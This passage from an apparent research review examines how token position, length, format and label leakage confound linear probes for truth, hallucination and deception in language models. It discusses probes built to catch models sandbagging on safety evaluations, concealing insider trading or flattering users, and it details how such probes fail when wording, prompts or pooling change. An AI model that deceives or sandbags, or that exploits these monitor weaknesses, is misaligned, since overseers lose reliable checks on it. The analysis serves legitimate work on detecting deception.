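Position helps predict the operation. For example, extracting facts from the problem tends to come early and stating the answer late. The reasoning was therefore divided into five equal intervals, and the Qwen3-8B probe was tested within each without retraining. Its AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.973. Position alone scored only 0.72 for this model over the whole reasoning text, so the small differences in position within an interval are very unlikely to explain these scores. But they can't be compared directly with the probe's overall score of 0.937, because four of the five intervals had enough examples of only five operations.

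The probe's advantage over a classifier on words is smaller, at 0.04 to 0.10. GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text, so the study can't show that the activations reveal an operation that the text does not. However, Jeong and colleagues found that the probe doesn't just track vocabulary. They compared each passage with one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. For all eight operations, the median probe score was closer to that of the passage with the same operation, though the confidence interval excluded zero for only five.

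The strictest form of stratification compares only examples of identical length. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, used it to test probes that predict how many separate propositions human annotators find in a sentence. The probes were trained on embeddings from dedicated sentence encoders, not the activations of a text-generating model. Token count had a correlation of 0.810 with the number of propositions, higher than that of two of the three probes. After they controlled for length, the correlation for token count was about zero, while those for the probes were 0.40 to 0.49. They also tested the probes on 2,341 pairs of sentences with different proposition counts but equal token counts, so that token count couldn't be used to rank them. The probes picked the sentence with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time.

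Matching discards data, and *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out that it discards the most where the groups differ most. It can also create associations through a collider, as with the replies about complicated topics, and it controls only for the matched variables. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of each. When the incorrect answer committed to a result first, the probe picked the correct answer in 76% of 185 pairs. In the other 52 pairs, its accuracy was 52%. Pairing removed differences between questions, but the probe still used something correlated with how early an answer commits to a result.

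### Wrong answers and the step that caused them

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, adjusted a probe's scores rather than the activations. The probe predicts whether a long piece of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3 will end in a correct answer. They regressed the probe's log odds on the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty and source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer was a number.

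| Score for predicting a correct answer | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Probe after controls | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Eleven features of the text | 0.778 | 0.773 |

The adjusted probe scores lower than the text classifier, but the comparison is unfair because the text classifier was not adjusted for length and difficulty. Without adjustment, the probe leads by about 0.035, which is less than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require as evidence that a probe uses information in the activations. Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe captures some information that those features miss.

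On a harder task, a rule based on length alone did as well as the probes. For each wrong answer, the researchers sampled continuations from many points in the reasoning to estimate the step after which the model could no longer recover. That step tends to come late, so their rule always guesses the same fraction of the way through the reasoning. On the 4B model, the rule's guess was within two steps of the estimated step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find that step was as close 46.3% of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two configurations.

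An error in the read positions complicates both results. The software added padding tokens to the start of the shorter texts in each batch, but the stored positions did not account for the padding. Each read therefore came up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half of the texts the read meant for the final step landed in an earlier one. Within a batch, shorter texts have more padding, so the size of the error depends on length, which helps predict whether the answer is correct. Subhnil and colleagues disclose the error but did not rerun the experiments. They think label noise is the bigger reason the probes failed to find the step.

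### Related examples on both sides of a split

Matched pairs and repeated attempts at one problem make it easier to contaminate the test set. Subhnil and colleagues sampled about four attempts per problem. When they split the data by attempt, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training set. This hardly changed the 4B model's AUROC, which was 0.817 when they split by attempt and 0.814 when they split by problem. It had a much larger effect on a secondary result, that the probe tends to miss failures caused by a single fatal step more often than failures that remained recoverable to the end. After controls, that gap was 3.7 percentage points with the split by problem and 8.5 with the split by attempt. Their threshold for a meaningful effect was 8 points, so the contaminated split would have reversed their conclusion for this model.

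A bad split can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong layer. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* trained probes on pairs of prompts whose text either agreed or conflicted with a known answer. These were the near-identical pairs that produced the below-chance accuracy reported earlier. When the two prompts in each pair were divided between the training and held-out sets, choosing the layer by held-out accuracy gave layer 20. On a separate matched test of whether the model had copied a false date or replaced it with the true one, layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63, while layer 28 had 0.98.

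Even a score of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it appears, because 95% of random directions at layer 28 scored between 0.09 and 0.91. That range is far wider than expected from the earlier calculation, which assumed equal noise in every component. A plausible reason is that real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a random direction can pick up one of the large differences by chance. Comparing a probe with the spread of random directions is therefore much more informative than comparing it with their average.

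The same paper reports the duplicated start marker that left a probe on Mistral-7B at chance. The extra marker changes the opening tokens and shifts every later index by one. An earlier run had given a below-chance AUROC of 0.397, but this did not reproduce and the paper withdraws it. Printing the token sequence that the model receives exposes the bug. Residualizing or matching on length would not have caught it, because adding one token to every example leaves the differences in length unchanged.

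## Truth probes compared across read positions

An alternative to correcting for position is to keep the texts and labels fixed, move the read position and see how much the score changes. Several groups have done this with truth probes, some of which predict whether a model's own answer is correct and others whether a statement it reads is true.

### Exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues had four models answer questions from ten datasets in free text and trained a separate logistic regression probe for each read position. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA (trivia questions), Winobias (deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to) and math problems.

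| Read position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last reply token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last reply token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

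The exact answer token did best in every column, beating the next-best position by between 0.02 and 0.18. To find it, they went through these steps:

1. They usually counted a reply as correct if it contained the gold label (the dataset's reference answer) before any wrong alternative.
2. If a question had a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules found the one in the reply.
3. If the question was open-ended, a program searched the reply for the gold label and took the match as the exact answer.
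4. If there was no match, Mistral-7B-Instruct received the question and the reply and copied out the short answer. It had up to five attempts to produce words that appear in the reply.
5. They dropped the question if every attempt failed.

On open-ended questions, step 3 therefore locates nearly all the correct answers and step 4 nearly all the wrong ones, so the selection rule depends on the label the probe has to predict. Suppose the gold label is "Hartford". In the reply "It is Hartford, Connecticut", the string match ends at "Hartford", so the probe reads that token. In the reply "It is Bridgeport, Connecticut", the extractor may copy "Bridgeport, Connecticut", and the probe then reads "Connecticut". A probe could tell these replies apart by checking whether the token names a state.

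If the extractor added an extra piece like this to 30% of the wrong answers and the string match never did, a probe that detected nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.65. Extraction errors would matter less. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA examples, each of the four models successfully extracted the answers from its own replies 95% to 99% of the time. Even if the extractor failed on 5% of replies, all of them wrong answers, and half of all answers were wrong, these failures alone would give an AUROC of 0.55. But the success rates don't limit the effect of extra pieces, because "Bridgeport, Connecticut" is a reasonable extraction.

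Step 5 prevents a more obvious leak, because a failed extraction would almost always mean a wrong answer. It also changes the mix of wrong answers, probably by removing evasive ones.

The selection rule is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Winobias questions have two possible answers, so the same rules should locate right and wrong answers alike, yet the exact answer token still beat the next-best position by 0.07 and 0.05. On TriviaQA, the average raw score that the model gave its own tokens predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.66 over the whole reply, and 0.68 and 0.71 over the exact answer alone. This average needs no training, so the improvement can't reflect patterns learned from the extractor. On Winobias, however, restricting the average to the exact answer made it slightly worse.

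A position-only baseline would help measure how much of the advantage comes from the selection rule. Besides the usual index and length, it should receive the number of tokens in the extracted answer. The main comparison by Orgad and colleagues includes scores based on the model's output and the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true, but no position-only baseline. Using the language-model extractor on every reply would remove the direct dependence on the gold label. Orgad and colleagues mention this option and say they used string matching for efficiency.

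Another test compared answers to the same question, which rules out that the probe only detects hard questions. The probe scored 30 sampled answers to each question, and choosing the highest-scoring one improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error. The extraction rule could still have contributed to this gain if it located right and wrong answers differently.

The rule also makes their results on transfer harder to interpret. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than a score based on the model's output. The exceptions were mostly within two groups of datasets, factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles) and common-sense tasks (Winobias, Winogrande and a test of whether one sentence follows from another). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truth separately for different skills. However,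 the factual questions are mostly open-ended while the common-sense tasks have fixed sets of answers, so the groups probably also differ in how the researchers located the answer. A probe that had partly learned how the extractor selects answers would also transfer within the factual group and fail outside it.

### The end of the first sentence

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, object that locating the exact answer in a reply requires knowing the correct answer, which nobody has when the probe is in use. This is true of the string match but not of an extractor that sees only the question and the reply. Such an extractor requires running another language model, but their alternative needs only a simple program that scans the reply from the left and stops at the first period that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation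 or someone's initials. The probe reads the last token of that first sentence.

They tested the rule on five question-answering datasets, with replies of at most 30 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moving from the last token of the reply to the end of the first sentence raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it rose only from 0.853 to 0.869. Mistral typically stops after one sentence, so the two rules usually pick nearly the same position. Llama often continues to the 30-token limit and repeats or contradicts itself. Asked whether two filmmakers had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". The two rules therefore pick tokens that follow different answers, so no single label fits both.

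The improvement could also come partly from length. When most replies run to the 30-token limit, their last tokens have almost the same index, so the probe gets little information about length. The index where the first sentence ends varies, so if correct answers tend to be shorter, truncating there gives the probe a new cue.

Two of the baselines give a rough idea of how much this matters. Predictive entropy measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own sampled answers. One version sums over tokens, so it tends to grow with length, and the other divides by length. After truncation on Llama, the two versions scored 0.788 and 0.574 on PsiLoQA, which suggests that the length of the first sentence helps to predict correctness there. On TriviaQA they scored 0.790 and 0.796, so length seems to matter little. Since the probe's AUROC rose by about 0.13 on both datasets, length is unlikely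 to be the main reason for the improvement, although a position-only baseline would test this more directly.

### Learned token selection

A detector can also learn which tokens to use. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, treat a reply as a set of tokens with one label for the whole set. They assume that a wrong reply contains at least a few tokens that reveal the error and a correct reply contains none. A small neural network scores every token, and the highest *k* scores represent the reply, where

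k = ⌊0.1 × number of tokens⌋ + 1.

For a 15-token reply, *k* is 2. Training raises the top scores in wrong replies and lowers them in correct ones, and an extra term keeps the scores of neighboring tokens similar. Training requires a label for each reply, but on a new reply the activations alone determine which tokens count. Because *k* grows with reply length, the method should also be less affected by length than a single maximum is.

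| Tokens used | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | Mistral-Nemo-12B, TriviaQA | Mistral-Nemo-12B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply token | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Second-to-last reply token | 0.878 | 0.778 | 0.849 | 0.807 |
| Last reply token | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| Learned selection | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

Learned selection beat the last token by 0.007 to 0.030. The test sets had only about 400 questions, so the smallest of these gains could easily be noise. The replies averaged between 10 and 17.5 tokens, so the last token was usually close to the answer. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who found a large advantage over the last token only for the model that kept writing after it had answered.

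The method also multiplies each activation by a factor based on how consistent the model's answers are across several samples. On the two Llama datasets, this scaling added 0.043 to the AUROC of learned selection, a larger effect than that of choosing between the last token and the learned tokens.

### Last token, mean and maximum

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests pooling rules on answers that the models read but did not write, so there is no need to extract them. The paper uses positive and negative Yelp reviews and TruthfulQA, which pairs questions that invite common misconceptions with true and false answers. Its probes are directions computed from the class means and the spread within each class. The pooled scores include only tokens in the answer or review.

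| Property | Model | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| Truth | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Truth | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.890 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.928 |

The maximum did worse than the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 on truth. The mean was slightly worse on truth and slightly better on sentiment, though no improvement on sentiment was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A plausible explanation is that a review expresses its sentiment throughout, while a claim becomes true or false only once it is complete.

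The comparison gives the last token an advantage over the maximum. The paper computes a new direction from averaged activations for the mean, but for the maximum it applies the direction fitted at the last token to every token, even though the class means and spread can be quite different at other tokens. A variant of the maximum that used the direction from averaged activations never beat the last token either, but no direction was fitted to individual tokens throughout the text. The results therefore don't show that a probe trained for the maximum would do worse.

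Much of the high score on truth may come from the wording of the answers. The last-token AUROCs were already between 0.82 and 0.89 one eighth of the way through the network, before the model had done much computation.

### Verdicts on unfinished statements

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize the assumption that the last token holds the truth signal. Their statements use simple templates such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia." No claim exists until the word "Latvia", but probes trained on the final token confidently classify earlier words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false.

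These verdicts can't reflect whether the statement is true. Attention is causal, so the activation at "in" is the same whether the next word is "Latvia" or "Estonia". The probe therefore gives both statements the same verdict at that token, which must be wrong for one of them.

The objection rules out using such a probe as a detector that runs on every token, but it is much weaker against the probe's score at the final token. Training fits *w* and *b* only to final tokens, so the score at "city" is unconstrained and may be far from zero for reasons unrelated to truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the verdicts as confident because they use conformal prediction, a method that turns a score into a set of labels with a chosen probability of including the right one. That probability is also guaranteed only for tokens like those used to calibrate the method.

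They tested the probes on 16 models, with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and counted as neither true nor false. When the researchers scored every token and kept the most confident class, the last-token probes did much worse than at the final token. Their own probe, sAwMIL, did about equally well in both tests. Its training has three stages:

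1. A classifier learns from whole statements, using one label per statement, which tokens best identify a class.
2. The researchers mark the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only if they fall in the part that completes the claim. All other tokens become negative examples.
3. A second classifier learns from these token labels.

sAwMIL trains one classifier each for true, false and neither, then combines the three. Its rule for selecting tokens is the same for true and false statements, so it doesn't leak the truth label. The rule requires knowing where the claim is completed, which is easy in a template and harder in ordinary text. The comparison with last-token probes is uneven because sAwMIL is trained on thousands of early tokens as negative examples and the other probes are trained on none. Retraining a last-token probe with early tokens as an extra class would make the comparison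 fairer.

The invented names may introduce another leak. A tokenizer will probably split "Staakess" into more pieces than a familiar name, which would put the final period at a later index. Part of the difference between "neither" and the other classes could then come from length or from unusual word fragments. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented names are stand-ins and need further validation.

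An intervention gives some evidence that directions fitted at the final token still relate to truth at other positions. The researchers shifted the activation at the last token before the answer along each probe's direction, then compared the change in log-probability for the correct answer with the change for a random sequence of the same length. The normalized effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the difference between the class means. It was 0.411 for a probe that models truth and negation separately, even though that probe was trained only on final tokens. A direction that encoded only information about the end of a sentence would be unlikely to have this effect. But a shift toward any plausible country name could also favor the correct answer over a random sequence, so a wrong country would be a stricter control.

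### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth without using labels. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once by "No" (*x*⁻), and reads the activation at the end. Exactly one version should be true, so the method looks for a probe *p* whose outputs for the two versions add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. It minimizes the average over all pairs of

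[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term enforces consistency, and the second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The result still doesn't indicate which side is "true", so someone has to check a few examples.

The final tokens create a shortcut, because a probe can reach zero loss by outputting 1 after every "Yes" and 0 after every "No", whatever the question. The method therefore normalizes the two sets separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and doing the same for "No". This reduces any component equal to +1 after every "Yes" and −1 after every "No" to zero.

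The pairing also prevents the probe from satisfying the loss with token position alone, provided "Yes" and "No" are one token each. Both versions of a question then have the same length and template, so a component that encodes only the token index has the same value in both, while the loss requires opposite outputs.

Normalization removes only the average difference between the two words, and critics ask what other differences remain. Suppose half of the questions are worded positively ("Is Riga in Latvia?") and half negatively ("Is Riga not in Latvia?"), and one component is +1 when "Yes" follows a positive question or "No" follows a negative one, and −1 otherwise. Its average is zero in both sets, so normalization does not remove it. It also flips sign within every pair, so a probe that reads it can bring the loss as close to zero as we like while classifying questions by their wording.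 Normalizing each wording separately would fix this case, but that requires knowing which property to look for.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe achieves the minimum loss while predicting that property instead of truth. A linear probe can do this only if the activations already combine the property with the final word. The problem is therefore more likely with a property that is useful for the model's predictions, such as whether the answer agrees with an opinion stated in the prompt, than with an arbitrary one. The loss also penalizes an output of 0.5 for both versions of a question, which pushes the probe toward yes or no even when the question has no answer, such as one about the invented city of Staakess.

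Niu and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.551 and 0.675 for contrast-consistent search across three models and four datasets. A supervised probe on the last token scored between 0.672 and 0.860. The task was to judge free-form answers, which don't come in "Yes" and "No" pairs, so these results may understate how well contrast-consistent search does in its intended setting.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

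Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, provide good evidence that truth probes use more than position and format. They used GPT-4o to locate every answer, right or wrong. They told it to return the short answer regardless of correctness, so if a reply claims that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, GPT-4o should return "Thomas Edison". In a manual check, it extracted answers with 96.6% accuracy.

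With this extractor, Luo and colleagues' probes at the last exact answer token reached AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.776 for Llama-3-8B and 0.817 for Mistral-7B. These scores show that a probe can perform well above chance when the token is selected without regard to whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues reported 0.83 and 0.85 with the extractor that depended on the gold label. The difference between the two sets of scores doesn't measure the leak, because Luo and colleagues also used base models instead of instruction-tuned ones and trained on 2,000 examples per dataset instead of up to 10,000.

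They then tested where the signal comes from. In a question such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". They stopped all later tokens from attending to the key tokens, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called an example question-anchored if this flipped the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

The two groups differ under this intervention by definition, so other tests are needed to show that the distinction is real. In one test, the researchers took questions paired with correct answers and replaced each question's key tokens with those of another question, so that the answer no longer fit. The probe's verdicts flipped much more often for question-anchored examples, and replacing random tokens had a smaller effect. In another test, they ran the model on the answer without the question. The probe's outputs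 changed substantially for question-anchored examples and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

Blocking attention to the key question tokens leaves the text, the template and every index unchanged, so a probe that relied only on the answer's length or position should give about the same verdict afterwards. The question-anchored verdicts flipped, so they must depend on the question's content. Blocking random question tokens had little effect, which suggests that general disruption of the model didn't cause the flips.

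The answer-anchored verdicts are harder to interpret. Removing the question moves the answer to an earlier index, so a stable verdict suggests that the probe isn't using the absolute index. But the answer's wording and length stay the same, and either could produce the verdict. Luo and colleagues found that models are less accurate on answer-anchored examples and that the questions tend to concern less popular subjects. A probe could do well by learning what answers about obscure subjects look like. That would help detect errors, but it would not show that the model had assessed the answer.

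The two pathways don't establish that truth signals concentrate at the answer, because Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they read the final token of the reply or the token just before the answer. At that earlier token, the model has not yet received the answer as input. The Winobias results are better evidence for concentration, since the exact answer token did best even though the selection rule should treat right and wrong answers alike. Niu and colleagues' work on learned selection also suggests concentration. Their detector wasn't told to look for the answer, but in the example they show, the highest-scoring tokens lay in or near it.

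## Deception probes when the text, template or pooling rule is changed

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model is misleading someone, and researchers hope to use them as alarms on deployed models. Most later work starts from a probe built by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes this probe, a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The test replies include some in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

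For each training example, the researchers insert a true statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as the model's reply. They use each statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The probe learns to tell from the reply tokens which instruction came before them, but training leaves out the last five tokens of the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that a sentence cut off at "The blue whale is the" can still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. To score a new transcript, the researchers average the probe's scores over every token of the reply.

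This design prevents some label leakage. Both classes contain the same reply, so neither its length nor the word at the read position predicts the label, and the token index differs only if the instructions differ in length. But the text before the read position explicitly contains the label.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports that the probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out deception scenarios. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) rebuilt the probe at layer 22 and got an AUROC of 0.963 on a set of role-playing replies. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the rebuilt probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones.

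Apollo Research warned when it published the results that the probe may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself, because it fired far less on ordinary replies that had nothing to do with deception. It also fired on honest confessions of earlier lies. A second probe, trained on role-playing replies, separated honest replies from deceptive ones well but could not separate deceptive replies from ordinary ones.

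### Removing the words that give the behavior away

If a probe partly detects text about a behavior, its score should fall when that text is removed. Boxo and colleagues tested this in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They filtered out tokens that reveal the behavior, such as a system prompt that requests it or reasoning that states it. The AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points out of 100, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely apply the same filter when they evaluate monitors that read only a model's output.

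They also trained models to show a behavior without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered data. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, which is practically chance, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered data.

These drops don't show that the probes merely match words. An instruction to underperform is a cause of sandbagging as well as a clue to it, so removing the instruction may also remove the internal state the probe is supposed to detect. Testing on the specially trained models avoids this problem, but it changes the model as well as the text, so some of the drop may come from poor transfer between models.

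*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that the probes rely on surface features. However, a probe that had lost its information would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the probe still separated the classes very well, but in reverse. Perhaps the probe scored malicious requests without those words as less malicious than the harmless requests. If so, the editing created a new difference between the classes, and the size of the drop overstates how much the probe depended on those words.

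### One fixed sentence for every answer

Two linked experiments changed the format of the replies instead. The first trained probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using Apollo's data, including the replies Llama-3.3-70B had written. These probes used the mean activation over the whole reply. Their mean AUROC on held-out examples from their own training dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, but they averaged 0.468 on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, at 0.157 to 0.273, so they tended to rank deceptive replies below honest ones.

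Format was an obvious possible cause, because the role-playing replies are free dialogue and the sandbagging replies are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. The second experiment replaced every sandbagging reply with a stock sentence that states only the chosen answer. It compared averaging over the whole reply with averaging over its last four tokens, using a separate role-playing probe for each. The main test was on Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used to choose the four-token window.

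| Pooling rule | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit moved the two AUROCs in opposite directions, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Under whole-reply pooling, the AUROC rose from 0.221 to 0.428, which is closer to chance. The edit removed most of whatever had been reversing the ranking, but it did not improve detection.

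After the edit, all replies have nearly the same wording and length, so any remaining departure of the AUROC from 0.5 must come from the chosen answer or from the prompt. The prompts contain a very strong cue, because nearly all the deceptive replies answer questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, while nearly all the honest ones answer questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Only 21 deceptive replies answer MMLU questions and only 29 honest replies answer WMDP questions, so a classifier given only the source of the question has an AUROC of 0.946. It is unknown whether the probes use this cue. Residualizing the activations on source would not show whether they do, because source nearly determines the label. The two opposite changes did appear within each source separately, though each source has very few examples of one class.

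The experiment has other weak points. The edit deletes the reasoning that the deceptive label was based on, so the edited replies may no longer count as deceptive. The fixed sentence hardly changed the whole-reply AUROC on Gemma-2-9B, so the pattern may be specific to Llama models. The code also opened a new assistant message in some training examples where it should have continued the existing one. Correcting this left the gap between the two changes at 0.395. In exploratory tests, removing only the markup tags made no meaningful difference, so the tags alone probably don't explain the reversal.

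*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tests whether padding the text changes a deception score. It compares prompts that tell Qwen2.5-1.5B to lie about 20 geographical facts with shorter, honest prompts. The score measures the rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions they span, and does not use a trained probe. It averaged 0.238 for lies and 0.160 for honest prompts. Adding "Note:" repeatedly to the honest prompts until the lengths matched raised their average to 0.179, but the AUROC stayed at 1.000. Nyoma concludes that the gap reflects deception and not length.

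That conclusion is too strong. Padding closed about a quarter of the gap, but the AUROC could not show this because it was already at its maximum. Repeating one word also adds little variety to the activations, whereas the role-play instructions in the lying prompts contain many different words. A fairer control would pad the honest prompts with an unrelated instruction of the same length.

### Sarcasm, recitals and false personas

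Conversely, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, kept the signs of deception but removed the intent to deceive. They applied Apollo's instruction-trained and role-playing probes to replies that they labeled honest, so any reply flagged as deceptive counted as a false positive. In one test, an actor rehearses a scene in which a student excuses late work with a made-up story about a grandmother's surgery. In others, the model completes a fact sarcastically or plays a game in which only wrong answers are allowed.

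Both probes had false positive rates between 87% and 100% on sarcasm, the wrong-answers game and recitals. Their rates were below 36% on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, even though these replies repeat the same lies. Pooling may explain part of this difference. In the examples that Gupta and colleagues print, the model surrounds the translation or paraphrase with helpful commentary, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the lie's contribution to the score.

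The rate also stayed below 36% for replies in the persona of an alien visitor, but the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so it contains no falsehood. For the medieval peasant persona, the rate was 96% with the role-playing probe and 4% with the instruction-trained probe.

Whether an alarm on the peasant is a mistake depends on the definition of a lie. Gupta and colleagues count the peasant's false beliefs as honest because nobody is trying to mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a persona's statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users receive the same false information either way. By that definition, the 4% rate could be a failure to detect lies.

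Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each question has a correct answer, given under an ordinary assistant prompt, and a false one, given under a persona prompt, such as that of a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The system prompt therefore reveals the label. In a second test, they put both answers under the persona prompt. The table shows AUROCs for four existing probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

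| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instruction-trained | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Apollo, role-playing | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Trained on paired replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The comparison is clean because the answers and each probe's rule for selecting tokens stay the same. The false answers also keep the same system prompt, so their scores don't change. The whole drop comes from the correct answers, which score as more deceptive when a persona's prompt precedes them. Results for the last probe in the table hardly change, probably because the honest and dishonest replies in its training data also had the same prompt.

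A further test separated truth from compliance with instructions. The model was asked to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One answer was correct but in round brackets, and the other was wrong but in square brackets. The instruction-trained Apollo probe scored 0.170, so it tended to rate the correct answer as more deceptive. Every other existing probe also scored below chance, except one that was inverted on several tests.

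Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a follow-up probe on simple facts plus questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The probe read the reply's closing marker, which is the same token in every example, and scored 0.976 when both answers were under the persona's prompt. They expect other confounders remain. On one of the other models, the follow-up probe passed all three of their confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under the persona's prompt.

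### Why token selection explained so little variance

Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens hardly matters. They trained about 2,000 Apollo-type probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the fact set, the layer and the tokens. The token choices were the first 5 reply tokens, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and only the chat-template tokens. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives each factor's share of the variance in AUROC.

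| Factor | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions in the system prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In the fixed-sentence experiment, by contrast, changing the pooling rule on the original replies moved the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577. The two results are compatible, mainly because the training data differ. Natarajan and colleagues gave both classes the same reply, so no choice of reply tokens could expose a difference in length, wording or format. The classes differed only in the instruction, and attention can carry that information to every later token, apparently including the template's. In the role-playing data, the replies differ between the two classes, so the choice of tokens also determines which of those differences the probe can learn.

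The share of variance also depends on how much each factor varied. The instruction pairs covered many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and some suited the test data much better than others. The format of the test replies was the same for every probe, so it contributed nothing. If AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.10 across all the probes, the instruction pair's 70.6% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.084 and the token rule's 0.6% to one of 0.008. The token rule's share reflects its average effect across instructions. If a rule helped with some instructions and hurt with others, those effects would largely cancel in that average and show up in the 23.6% of variance that the four factors left unexplained on Gemma.

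Other results also show that training data can matter more than the read position. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In one dataset, the model lies by denying that it knows how to do something hazardous. A probe trained on other data scored 0.12 on this dataset when it read the last token of a follow-up question. A probe trained on half of this dataset, reading the same token at the same layer, scored 0.95 on the other half. Information about lying was therefore available at that token, but the first probe had learned something inversely related to lying in this dataset.

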